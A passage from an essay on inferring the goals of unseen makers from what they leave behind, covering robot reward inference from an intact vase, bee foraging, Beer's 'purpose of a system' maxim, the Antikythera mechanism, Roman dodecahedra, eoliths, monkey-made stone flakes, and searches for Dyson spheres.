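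With enough such assumptions, an observer can recover a person's goal despite some errors in the person's choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows this for choices based on false beliefs about the surroundings. The method requires a model of how the person's beliefs and wishes combine to produce each choice, and that model serves as the normative assumption.

### The unbroken vase

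The traveller has no behaviour to watch, but some researchers have tried to infer goals from what behaviour leaves behind. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that a room where somebody has been living is already arranged to suit that person. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice walk around the room, but she has done so and the vase is still intact. Most ways of crossing the room carelessly would have broken it, so she probably wanted to keep it whole.

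The inference compares likelihoods. Suppose a careless person has a 1/2 chance of breaking the vase each time they cross the room, and a careful person never breaks it. The vase would survive five crossings by the careless person with probability 1/32, so finding it intact favours care by 32 to 1. The carpet in the same room is much less informative about whether Alice likes walking on it, because it would look the same either way. A carpet that marks easily would be more informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a pristine carpet that lies on a path to the goal, from which a robot can infer that people have deliberately kept off it.

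Shah and colleagues turned this into a calculation. For each possible reward function, they add up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state:

p(present state | reward) = Σ p(history | reward)

The method models Alice as someone who usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, as in the example with e^v, and searches for the reward function that makes the present state most probable. The calculation is the same as in the traveller example, except that it also sums over possible histories, since a person with one goal might have reached the same state in many ways.

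They tested the method in small simulated worlds and compared it with two simpler rules. One penalised any departure from the present state, and the other penalised making states harder to reach. With all three, the robot left the vase intact. In another room, a toy train ran along a track, and the robot could break the train by stepping on it. Under the first rule, the robot broke the train at once, because a moving train keeps changing the state. The new method gave no weight to the train's position because it did not help explain the present state, and the robot left the train intact.

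In a third world, an orchard, the robot had no instructions. It found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started. Only the new method led the robot to pick more apples. In another test, a train needed a fresh battery to keep running. Alice had started with two batteries, and now one was left and the train was still running. The method inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, since either preference would explain the missing one. The robot correctly delivered the last battery, but if Alice had valued spare batteries, an observer who relied on this inference would have misjudged her.

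The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the method gave it almost no weight, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes on which she could have broken the vase.

The observer also has to guess how long the maker worked. If Alice had time for only a step or two, almost any goal fits the result. If the observer overestimates this time, the intact vase looks like stronger evidence that she cared about it, but the apples look like evidence that she was indifferent to them, because someone who wanted apples would have picked far more than two in a hundred steps. Likewise, the traveller's half-finished structure might be a year's work by builders who cared about it greatly or a century's work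 by builders who hardly cared.

The tests were simple, and the researchers gave the method a description of how each world worked and a list of features that might matter. Without knowing how a world works, it would be hard to tell whether anyone had made a given feature. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), tries to avoid listing every possible history by simulating backwards from the observed state. It accepts that the state of the world can't fully replace other evidence about what people want. As one reason, Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the air, but nobody put it there to please them, so the method would never infer that they want it.

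If pipes cross a plain in straight lines but bend around a patch of brittle crystals, and none of the crystals is broken, the traveller could still infer that the builders probably wanted to leave the crystals alone. The bend is good evidence of this because it would waste pipe under almost any other goal.

### Whose crumbs are these?

*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) tested whether people reason about traces in a similar way. Forty American adults saw plans of 23 rooms. Each plan was a 7-by-7 grid with three possible goals in the corners, up to three doors, sometimes walls, and a single pile of cookie crumbs. Somebody had come in through a door and gone straight to a corner, dropping the crumbs on the way. The participants used sliders to rate how likely each corner was to have been the goal and, if there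 was more than one door, how likely the person was to have used each.

The researchers compared the answers with those of a computer model. For each door and corner, the model weighs the routes a person might take, strongly favouring efficient ones. It assumes that crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere along a route, so if a 5-square route and a 10-square route both pass through the crumbs, the crumbs are twice as probable on the shorter one. The model then calculates which doors and goals best explain the pile.

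People's average answers closely matched the model's, with a correlation of 0.94 overall (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.96), 0.95 for goals and 0.92 for doors. Their answers were also uncertain in the same cases as the model's. For example, one pile of crumbs made the goal clear, but the visitor could have used either door. A simpler statistical model based on the crumbs' distances from the goals and doors could not account for the answers, so people weren't just choosing the nearest corner.

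The study shows that people's judgements resemble Bayesian inference, but not that they are right about real visitors. The experimenters designed the rooms to produce different patterns of certainty. They also told the participants that every visitor wanted one of three things and walked directly towards it. This gave the participants a complete list of goals and a normative assumption, both of which the traveller lacks. Neither the model nor the participants could have identified the goal of a visitor who wandered in wanting something else.

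Other traces can reveal what somebody knew as well as what they wanted. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe a study in which young children looked at pictures of a dresser with some drawers open and others closed. The children inferred from the pattern whether a person had been searching for an object or just playing, and how sure the person was of its location. A searcher who opened every drawer from the top down to the fourth probably didn't know where to look, while one who opened only the fourth probably did. Both may have wanted the same thing, so an observer who ignored their beliefs could easily mistake a difference in knowledge for a difference in goals.

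### Honeybees that come home half full

A small feature can distinguish between two goals that call for nearly the same behaviour. Worker honeybees carry nectar home in a pouch called the crop, but they often leave a good source before the crop is full. In *Honeybees Maximize Efficiency by Not Filling Their Crop*, Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985) asked why.

Natural selection might have shaped the bees to maximise either their net rate of energy gain or their efficiency. The net rate is the energy collected minus the energy spent, divided by the time taken. Efficiency is the same net gain divided by the energy spent. A bee that maximises either will seek out rich flowers, fly directly to them and bring nectar home, so most of its behaviour doesn't show which one it maximises. The size of its load is more useful. Each extra drop of nectar adds weight, so the bee spends more energy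 on the rest of the trip, and this matters more for efficiency than for the rate.

The following numbers are invented to show the difference.

| Load | Energy collected | Energy spent | Minutes | Net gain per minute | Net gain per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half full | 50 | 2 | 10 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Full | 100 | 5 | 16 | 5.9 | 19 |

A bee that maximised its net rate of energy gain would fill its crop, while one that maximised efficiency would turn back with its crop only partly full. Researchers had bees collect small amounts of sugar solution from artificial flowers and varied the flight distance between flowers, which changed how far the bees had to carry what they had already collected. The bees' loads agreed with the predictions for efficiency, not those for net rate.

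Selection may favour efficiency, even though a colony also needs food quickly, because a worker can do only a limited amount of flying before it wears out. If a worker can use 1,000 units of energy in its life, it brings home a net 24,000 units with the half loads in the table, but only 19,000 with the full loads.

The study did what Amin and Singh recommend, by changing the surroundings until two goals led to different behaviour. Like every such comparison, it can only compare the goals on its list. The biologist Josué Núñez had suggested that bees come home early to exchange information with the rest of the colony. Part-filled crops fit that goal too, and separating it from efficiency requires further predictions about when information would be most useful. Efficiency is not the final goal either, since Williams's account of adaptation would make it a means of spreading genes.

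### When a product has several makers

All these methods look for one goal, but many products come from people who wanted different things. Suppose one group of builders wants a factory by the river, another wants it by the mine ten kilometres away, and they settle on a site halfway between. A traveller who assumes a single goal will look for some attraction at the site, find none, and may even conclude that the builders disliked both water and ore.

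More products would help the traveller. Shah and colleagues suggest treating a room as the work of several people who have different tasks but share some preferences, such as not breaking vases. If the traveller finds factories in many different places and none has damaged the crystals, she can infer that the builders agreed on leaving the crystals undamaged, even though she can't tell what they disagreed about.

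Side effects also make a maker's goals harder to infer. The makers of a factory that warms the surrounding ground may have wanted to heat a nearby city, or the warmth may just be waste heat from the machines. Organisms likewise have features that selection never favoured for their own sake. The observer needs to know whether the makers would have changed the design to keep the effect. If they added thick insulation that left only the side facing the city open, the heating was probably intended.

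### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Institutions combine compromises with side effects, and their members often state a purpose for them. Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations), advised people to disregard the stated purpose, on the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought this was a better starting point than anybody's good intentions, and that it made no sense to claim that a system's purpose was something it constantly failed to do.

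The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (2025). A cancer hospital might cure only two thirds of its patients because cancer is hard to treat, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. The Ukrainian army's purpose isn't to fight Russia to a stalemate, and New York's buses don't run in order to emit carbon dioxide. Systems fail, meet opponents and have side effects that their managers would gladly avoid. Alexander also objected that people often use the maxim to accuse an institution of intending its worst results.

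Defenders replied that he had taken a rule of thumb too literally. They read Beer as warning against excusing a system by its stated aims. If an office is meant to issue permits quickly but has issued them slowly for twenty years, anyone who wants to understand it should study what keeps it slow and who benefits. Others pointed out that in cybernetics, a system's purpose can mean the state it tends to return to after a disturbance, whether or not anyone intended it. This resembles Yudkowsky's view that a goal is worth attributing when it lets us predict the final result better than the steps leading to it.

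These replies save a useful piece of advice, but not the maxim as Beer worded it. A system does countless things, and the maxim provides no way to tell its purpose from its side effects. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about economists who read people's preferences directly from their choices, noting that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal need not have wanted to fail. Alexander's hospital example is easy to handle with likelihoods. A hospital that wanted to cure exactly two thirds of its patients and one that wanted to cure them all would have the same record today, so we can't tell them apart from the record. But if a better drug arrived, the first would have to refuse it or treat fewer people, while the second would use it.

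The slow permit office is a harder case, and a change in its circumstances would again help. Suppose its budget doubles and permits take just as long. If an office meant to be quick would stay this slow one time in ten, and one meant to be slow would do so six times in ten, the unchanged delay is six times as likely if the slowness is deliberate. Even then, it may not have been planned by any one person. The clerks may want to avoid blame and the legislators may want to look strict, and the delay may result from each group getting part of what it wants.

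There may also be an optimiser without a designer. If offices that displease powerful applicants lose their funding, the surviving offices will tend to please those applicants, even if every employee sincerely believes in the official aim. Beer's advice is most useful here, because employees could describe their intentions truthfully and still not explain why their office survived.

The traveller can't double the budget of an abandoned structure or interview its staff, but she could look for signs that its makers noticed an effect and responded to it. If the oldest parts of the factory let their heat escape and the newer parts have pipes that carry it to the city, then heating the city became one of the builders' aims, even if it wasn't one when they began.

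## How has the inference fared on objects from the human past?

Archaeologists often have to infer a maker or a purpose from an object alone, and later finds sometimes show whether they were right. They usually already know that people lived in the area at the time, so their prior odds of a maker are much higher than the traveller's. Most of their cases therefore test how well people can infer an object's purpose rather than whether it had a maker. The exceptions are some very old chipped stones, which may have had no maker.

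### The Antikythera mechanism

In 1901, sponge divers working with the Greek navy raised a lump of corroded bronze and wood from an ancient shipwreck off the island of Antikythera. Staff at the museum in Athens were busy with statues from the same ship and took little notice of it. In May 1902 the museum's director, Valerios Stais, and his cousin Spyridon saw a gear wheel in one of the pieces.

The wheel showed that somebody had made the object, although nobody knew what it did. Scholars disagreed about who could have made it. Stais thought it was an astronomical clock, but most scholars considered it too complex to be as old as the rest of the cargo. The ship sank in about 70–60 BC, and the next known machines of similar complexity are clocks from the 14th century. The scholars knew a great deal about the ancient Greeks, which is the kind of independent evidence Sober asks for, but still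 underestimated what Greek craftsmen could do. The traveller's guess that one builder in ten could make a superconducting cable might be too low for the same reason.

Albert Rehm, a German philologist, was the first to propose that the Antikythera mechanism was an astronomical calculator. His notes of 1905–06 describe a display in which rings showed the positions of the planets. Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*, credit him with anticipating their own display, but say the mechanism he proposed was completely wrong because he had so little data.

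Better evidence came from counting teeth. The historian Derek de Solla Price and the physicist Charalampos Karakalos made X-ray and gamma-ray images of the fragments in 1971, and Price published the results in *Gears from the Greeks* (1974). When one wheel drives another, the ratio of their teeth fixes their relative speeds. For one train of wheels, Price obtained

(64/38) × (48/24) × (127/32) = 254/19

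The Moon travels round the zodiac almost exactly 254 times in 19 years. If the first wheel in this train turns once a year, the last one keeps pace with the Moon. The wheel with 127 teeth is especially informative because 127 is a prime factor of 254, so a simple train can't produce this ratio unless one wheel has 127 teeth or a multiple of 127. A maker who only wanted to speed up a shaft would have had no reason to cut such an awkward number. However, damage left some counts uncertain by a tooth or so, and Price used the astronomy to help him choose among the possible counts, so the fit was not a fully independent test.

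In 2005 a team scanned the fragments by X-ray computed tomography, which combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. *Decoding the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculator Known as the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues, 2006) reported the results. One wheel had 223 teeth, another prime number, and eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months, called the Saros. Here the inscriptions provided a separate check. *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* (Freeth, 2014) describes a spiral dial on the back with symbols that give the type and time of each predicted eclipse. The scans also revealed a pin on one wheel that fits into a slot on another with a slightly different centre, so the second wheel speeds up and slows down as it turns, much as the Moon does in the sky.

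The writing on the back cover of the Antikythera mechanism works as a user manual. It describes a front display that showed the planets as "little spheres" and the Sun as a golden one. The front cover lists the planets' cycles relative to the Sun, and in 2016 researchers read the number 462 in the part about Venus. Babylonian astronomers knew that Venus completes about 5 of these cycles in 8 years, or more accurately 720 in 1,151 years. But 1,151 is prime, so the more accurate period would need a wheel with 1,151 teeth. The number 462 fits a period of 289 cycles in 462 years, which matches the more accurate Babylonian period to about 3 parts in a million. Since 289 is 17 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, much smaller wheels can produce it.

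Only about a third of the Antikythera mechanism survives, and the gearing for the planets is missing. To reconstruct it, Freeth and colleagues had to guess how the designer worked. They suppose that he took two known periods, p/q and r/s, combined them into (p + r)/(q + s), and repeated this until he found a period that was accurate, needed only small wheels and let several planets share a wheel. This procedure gives the numbers on the front cover for Venus and Saturn, and leaves almost no choice of period for the other planets. But the researchers devised it to explain the Venus and Saturn numbers, so matching them is only weak evidence for it. A legible number for Mars or Jupiter would be a better test. The researchers also added a pointer for the places where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, and say that no direct physical evidence supports it.

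The mechanism's fine teeth and tightly packed wheels are evidence of skill, but they would be equally good evidence of skill in a machine for grinding flour. The evidence of purpose came from the writing and from numbers that match astronomical cycles. The traveller couldn't read an alien manual, but she could count the teeth in the chrome machine and compare their ratios with the movements of the planet's moons. She still wouldn't know why anyone wanted such a machine. Even "astronomical calculator" is an incomplete description of the Greek device, because one of its dials tracks a four-year cycle of athletic games. Scholars have linked the device to Rhodes, Pergamon and the colonies of Corinth, but they don't know who ordered it or what the owner wanted it for.

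### The Roman dodecahedra

People have found over a hundred Roman dodecahedra since 1739. They are small, hollow copper-alloy objects from the 2nd to the 4th centuries AD, with twelve five-sided faces. Each face has a round hole in the middle, the holes differ in size, and a knob sticks out at every corner. Nobody doubts that metalworkers cast them, because no known natural process would form copper alloy into a hollow dodecahedron with knobs.

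No one knows what the dodecahedra were for, a situation Sober allowed for in his endnote on tools. People have suggested candle holders, surveying instruments, pipe gauges, gaming pieces, frames for knitting gloves and religious objects. The finds provide few ways to choose between these. A measuring instrument should have a scale or standard dimensions, but the dodecahedra carry no numbers or letters, and their holes vary from one example to the next. A tool in daily use should show wear, but they rarely do. If, using invented numbers, an everyday tool would look this fresh one time in ten and a treasured ornament eight times in ten, the lack of wear would favour an ornament by 8 to 1. It wouldn't show what kind of ornament it was or why it needed holes.

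A religious use is hard to rule out because it predicts so little. A sacred object might be large or small, and its owner might handle it daily or lock it away. Demonstrations with replicas don't show what an object was for either. Knitting a glove on a replica dodecahedron shows that it can serve as a knitting frame, but so can many objects with holes and knobs.

The dodecahedra also lack the kind of detail that revealed the Greek mechanism's purpose. Changing one wheel in a gear train spoils the result of the whole train, so the numbers of teeth fit very few purposes. A hole in a dodecahedron fits any rod, candle or finger that is thin enough. Finding more dodecahedra with the same uninformative features adds little evidence. Finding one attached to another object, or a Roman picture of someone using one, might be more informative than finding another hundred.

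### Eoliths

Simple objects are harder to recognise as made by someone. In 1885 Benjamin Harrison, an amateur naturalist, began collecting crudely chipped flints in Kent. The geologist Joseph Prestwich published them in 1891, and they won general acceptance as tools from the Pliocene, which ended about 2.6 million years ago. Other collectors reported similar flints, known as eoliths, from East Anglia and continental Europe. The English finds helped persuade people that Piltdown Man, a forged fossil, was real.

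Critics argued that natural processes were much more likely to produce such flints than the collectors supposed. In *L'origine des éolithes* (1905), the French archaeologist Marcellin Boule described a cement works near Mantes where machines churned chalk and flints in water. Some of the flints came out chipped like eoliths, although nobody had tried to shape them. Samuel Hazzledine Warren experimented on flints and argued the same year that stones also chip one another when gravel beds sink and shift.

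These results showed that eoliths could form without a toolmaker, but not that any particular one had. Alfred Barnes looked for a statistical difference in *The Differences between Natural and Human Flaking on Prehistoric Flint Implements* (1939). A person who wants to knock a flake off a stone has to strike near an edge with an angle of less than 90°, whereas pressure in the ground also breaks stones at blunter edges. Barnes measured these angles and proposed accepting a collection as human work only if no more than a quarter of them were 90° or over. The eoliths had too many blunt angles to pass. His test applies only to collections, because one blunt angle doesn't show whether a person flaked a particular stone.

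The way people gathered eoliths made the mistake easier. Suppose natural chipping makes one flint in 10,000 look like a scraper. A gravel bed with ten million flints will contain about a thousand "scrapers", and a keen collector may take those and leave the rest. The traveller would make the same error if she searched a whole planet for a cable but used the chance of a natural one forming at a single spot. Similar disputes continued long after Barnes. In the 1960s the anthropologist Louis Leakey argued that a site at Calico in California contained very early tools, but most archaeologists do not accept the claim.

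### Flakes that monkeys make by accident

Monkeys pursuing other goals can leave stones that look even more like tools than gravel does. *Wild monkeys flake stone tools* (Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues, 2016) reported that wild bearded capuchins in Brazil deliberately break stones and unintentionally produce sharp flakes. The monkeys pound stones against cobbles embedded in rock. They seem to want minerals or lichen, according to the University of Oxford's *Monkeys are seen making stone flakes so humans are ‘not unique’* (2016). Researchers collected 111 of the broken stones from the surface and from excavations, and matched flakes to the stones they had come from, according to Scientific American's *Wild Monkeys’ Stone “Tools” Force a Rethink of Human Uniqueness*. The flakes had sharp edges and curved, scoop-shaped surfaces called conchoidal fractures, and the monkeys had often struck several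 from one stone. Archaeologists had taken all of these features as signs of human work.

Nobody had seen the capuchins use the flakes. Wasserman and Thompson (2017), in *Capuchin monkeys can make and use stone tools*, replied that there is clear evidence that capuchins can make and use tools. If so, the flakes show how this group behaves rather than the limit of what capuchins can do, and an archaeologist with only the stones would have seen neither.

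The macaques of Lobi Bay in Thailand provided a larger test. They crack oil palm nuts between stones, and sometimes hit one stone with the other. *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,119 pieces of stone, including 133 complete flakes, from 40 places where the macaques had done this. The paper lists five things archaeologists expect to find together where people made flakes on purpose: many pieces in a small area, kinds of stone in different proportions from those available locally, repeated conchoidal flakes, overlapping scars on the stones the flakes came from, and suitable striking angles. The macaques' stones met these expectations well, except that they were the same rock as their surroundings.

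The researchers then compared the macaque flakes with stones from African sites between 3.3 and about 1.5 million years old, most of them belonging to the early toolmaking tradition called the Oldowan. They replaced more and more of the flakes in each Oldowan sample with macaque flakes until a statistical test could detect the difference. The paper is inconsistent about how many they had to replace, giving 30 to 70% in one place and 20 to 30% in another. Either way, failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the flakes are the same, particularly in small samples. On average, the macaque flakes were smaller and thicker than most of the ancient ones, and had less cutting edge for their weight than those from any of the sites, a difference that would matter to a maker who wanted to cut things.

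Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, added a third species, the yellow-breasted capuchin. At a Brazilian farm, these monkeys crack nuts by raising a stone in both hands and bringing it down with little control. This also produces flakes, and the researchers conclude that any primate that pounds with suitable stone will produce them. They think a monkey reused one flake as a small hammer, which left three more chips along an edge. Archaeologists would normally read such chips as deliberate sharpening. In one statistical comparison, the whole collection fell among those of the Early Acheulean, a later and more skilled human tradition.

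But collections of flakes differed even though single flakes did not, so the useful evidence, as with Barnes's angles, was how common each feature was in a collection. The capuchins' flakes had larger and more variable striking angles than Oldowan ones, and more of them came from the outer surface of the stone. On 77% of the capuchins' flaked stones, all the removals were on one face and in one direction, while Oldowan toolmakers often worked a stone from several sides.

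### Making a flake and using it

After these finds, a heap of conchoidal flakes is still good evidence that an animal was striking stones, but much weaker evidence that the animal wanted flakes, because they may be by-products of getting food. The difficulty is greatest for the oldest claimed tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, which are about 3.3 million years old and have marks of pounding as well as flaking. Smithsonian Magazine's *stone flakes made by monkeys raise questions about early human tools* reports that Proffitt told New Scientist he wouldn't go so far as to say that early tools in general were accidents.

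Archaeologists used to treat repetition as strong evidence of intention, but an animal that cracks nuts every day also repeats itself. Refitting, which means fitting flakes back onto the stone they came from, shows the order of the blows. The macaque researchers refitted 70 pieces into 21 sets, and one hammerstone had lost 24 flakes in three separate phases, so a long sequence is not enough to show intention. Refitting is better evidence if it shows that the maker turned the stone or trimmed an edge to prepare for the next blow. *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees* (Arroyo, Hirata and colleagues, 2016) explains that a nut-cracker, unlike a toolmaker, is aiming at the nut and not the stone.

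Wear can show what a stone hit or cut. In *Use-Wear Patterns on Wild Macaque Stone Tools Reveal Their Behavioural History* (2013), Haslam, Gumert and colleagues examined 60 stones they had collected after observing how macaques used them. They developed an index to tell from the damage alone whether a stone had chipped open oysters or pounded unattached shellfish. *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* (2026) cites such patterns to support the view that different kinds of pounding leave traces archaeologists can recognise. The early Oldowan stones that lost flakes generally lack battering where the blows landed, which suggests that their users were not simply pounding food with them.

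Context can supply evidence that the stones themselves lack. Within the last two million years or so, toolmakers often chose fine-grained stone for flakes and harder stone for hammers, whereas the yellow-breasted capuchins' hammers were similar in size and shape to other stones nearby. Bones about 3.34 million years old from Dikika, Ethiopia, have marks that some researchers attribute to sharp flakes, though others dispute this. If the marks are cuts, somebody was using sharp edges at about the time of the Lomekwi stones.

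Even a flake with wear from cutting meat may not have been made for that purpose. Many researchers suspect that toolmaking began when early humans or their relatives noticed the sharp waste from their pounding and picked some of it up. If so, nobody designed the first flakes used for cutting. To show that somebody intended to make a flake, archaeologists need evidence of how the stone was worked as well as evidence from the cutting edge.

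## How has the inference fared in the search for technology beyond Earth?

Astronomers who search for alien technology don't know whether there are any makers, what they would want or what they could build. Archaeologists who puzzle over a Roman dodecahedron at least know that Romans made it. The traveller is as uncertain as the astronomers, but she can walk up to the cable, while they usually have only a few measurements of light from a source many light-years away.

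### Waste heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a sign of technology that depends little on anyone's goals. He argued that a growing civilisation might eventually want all the energy of its star, and surround the star with structures to catch the light. However the civilisation used the energy, nearly all of it would end up as heat, which the structures would have to radiate into space. The star would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Most versions of this "Dyson sphere" are swarms of separate satellites, because no known material could support a solid shell.

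Blain (2024), in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia–2MASS-selected stars?*, gives the heat balance approximately as

L ≈ R² × (T / 300)⁴

Here L is the star's power output divided by the Sun's, R is the sphere's radius divided by the Earth's distance from the Sun, and T is the sphere's temperature in kelvin. A sphere the size of the Earth's orbit around a star like the Sun would be at about room temperature and shine most brightly at wavelengths about twenty times longer than those of visible light. A sphere four times as wide would have half the temperature.

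The heat is a by-product of using energy, a convergent means that builders with very different goals could share. The argument still assumes that they want far more energy than a planet supplies, take it from a star, and release the heat in all directions at a temperature our telescopes can detect. Blain points out that builders could direct their heat away from neighbouring stars and beam imitation starlight towards those stars. He estimates that the beams would need only a few millionths of their star's output.

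Dust causes a more serious problem, because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, note that their model of a partial Dyson sphere is identical to a standard model of a thin disc of dust. They cite an estimate that one old star in 10,000 has warm, bright dust around it. If one star in a billion had a Dyson sphere (an invented figure), an infrared excess would be 100,000 times more likely to come from dust than from a Dyson sphere. Like heaviness, an infrared excess is weak evidence of builders because nature produces it too.

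### Searches of whole galaxies

Researchers in the Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies search looked for galaxies whose inhabitants had enclosed most of the stars, using data on about 100,000 galaxies from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the sky in infrared. They found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into heat at the expected wavelengths, which gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 do. About 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with turning more than half of their starlight into heat, but these included galaxies such as Arp 220, where dust around newborn stars accounts for the glow.

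In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki (2016) questioned whether builders would make that kind of galaxy. Most starlight comes from stars much brighter than the Sun, and a sphere of habitats around a single red giant could need as much material as a thousand Jupiters. Builders who wanted energy rather than living space could use much thinner collectors and run them much colder. An engine can turn at most 1 − T_cold / T_hot of its heat into work. For starlight at 5,000 kelvin, this limit is 94% if the engine gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin and 99.9% at 3 kelvin.

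Lacki considered galaxies shrouded in artificial dust barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Such a galaxy would be a bright microwave source, but he found no source with the right spectrum in a catalogue from the Planck satellite. This rules out such dust shrouding any galaxy like the Milky Way within about 2.3 billion light-years, a region containing some 3 million galaxies.

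He concludes that societies able to engineer whole galaxies are so rare that they essentially don't exist, and that we are probably alone, doomed or both. The first conclusion is reasonable for galaxies altered in the ways he and others have searched for. The second also assumes that, if technological societies were common and long-lived, at least one would have spread through a galaxy and rebuilt it. A society could want energy without doing this, and cooling the collectors from 300 to 3 kelvin raises an engine's efficiency by only about six percentage points.

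### Seven stars with too much infrared

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looked for partial Dyson spheres around individual stars. Suazo and colleagues combined WISE data with two star catalogues and applied a series of filters.

| Filter | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light-years | about 5 million |
| Detected at two mid-infrared wavelengths | about 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a Dyson sphere model | 11,243 |
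| Not in a nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Strong enough infrared signal | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

Of the 361 stars rejected in the final step, 328 overlapped with another source. The seven stars that passed were all M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. Their infrared light matched what would be expected from structures at 100 to 275 kelvin that caught 3% to 16% of the starlight. Young stars often have dusty discs, but these stars didn't flicker as young stars usually do. Collisions between planets can also produce a lot of warm dust, but nobody had seen such extreme discs around M dwarfs. Suazo and colleagues said that none of the known natural explanations clearly fitted, but that it was too early to conclude that the stars had Dyson spheres.

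They also considered distant galaxies behind the stars. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). They estimated that about 1 star in 90,000 would have a suitable galaxy almost directly behind it. Multiplying this by the roughly 200,000 stars with a clear mid-infrared signal, they got about two false candidates. This looks too low, because a galaxy could supply the signal that put a star in that group. Multiplying by all 5 million stars gives about 55, although inspection would have caught many of them.

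Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven stars. M dwarfs seldom emit steady radio waves that strong, but some galaxies do. Blain considered one rare type, the hot dust-obscured galaxy, which is faint in visible light, very bright in the infrared, and found about once in every ten square degrees of sky. Among 5 million stars, one would expect 0.12 chance alignments with such galaxies within 1 arcsecond, but 3 to 4 within 5 or 6 arcseconds, which Blain considered closer to the search's effective radius. If two alignments are expected, the chance of exactly seven is about 1 in 290, but if four are expected, it is about 1 in 17. A modest underestimate of the expected number could therefore make the seven stars look much stranger than they were.

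Sharper observations have since supported the explanation that background galaxies produce the excess infrared light. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) traced the radio waves near candidate G to a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the candidates with detailed spectra were ordinary M dwarfs with no signs of youth, which leaves the excess unexplained if it comes from the stars. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared each star's position with the centre of the infrared glow. They found strong evidence of a background source for candidates B and C, suggestive evidence for A, ambiguous evidence for E and F,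 and no clear sign of one for D.

Then Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, reported observations of candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each star has a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away that supplies nearly all the infrared excess. Star D contributes only about 2% of the light at a wavelength of 15 micrometres. A Dyson sphere at the inferred temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, so it would look like part of the star. Candidate D had seemed the least contaminated of the original seven only because its galaxy was too close for the earlier method to separate from the star.

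### How long an untended swarm would last

A survey can only find structures that still exist. In *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025), Lacki calculated how long a swarm would survive if nobody steered it. The time before a typical satellite collides with another is roughly

orbital period / (2π × fraction of the starlight caught)

In a full swarm of satellites on random orbits throughout a thick shell, at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, the first collision would typically happen after about two months. The fragments would then hit other satellites and create more fragments. Once under way, this collisional cascade could destroy the swarm in days. A swarm that caught a tenth of the light would typically last ten times as long before its first collision, which is still less than two years.

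Even if builders arranged the orbits so that they didn't cross, the gravity of planets and other stars, and the pressure of light, would gradually disturb the arrangement. According to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which summarises Lacki's work, Jupiter would destroy an untended swarm in our own system within several hundred thousand years. A sparse swarm could last longer. Lacki gives the example of 340 Earth-sized plates meant to attract distant astronomers' attention by crossing in front of the star. In random orbits at the Earth's distance, each would go about a million years before a collision, which is still far shorter than the life of the star.

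Blain calculated that if no more than one star in 5 million has a Dyson sphere now, and every star had one at some time in 10 billion years, each sphere must have lasted less than 2,000 years on average. He expected abandoned wreckage to last much longer, so he concluded that Dyson spheres can't have been common. Lacki's calculation weakens this argument. If every star had once had a swarm for 1,000 years, and each swarm disappeared soon after its builders stopped maintaining it, a survey of 5 million stars would find only about half a swarm on average, so finding none would be unsurprising.

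### Pulses every 1.34 seconds

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed an odd signal in the charts from a new radio telescope. A faster recording in November showed pulses 1.34 seconds apart, more regular than those of any known natural source beyond the Solar System. The source stayed fixed relative to the stars, so it wasn't interference from Earth. Bell and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, half-jokingly labelled it LGM-1, for "little green men".

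Hewish tested whether the pulses came from a transmitter on a planet. If they did, they should arrive slightly closer together when the planet's orbit carried it towards us and slightly further apart when it moved away. He found only the change caused by the Earth's own motion. In December Bell found a second pulsing source in another part of the sky.

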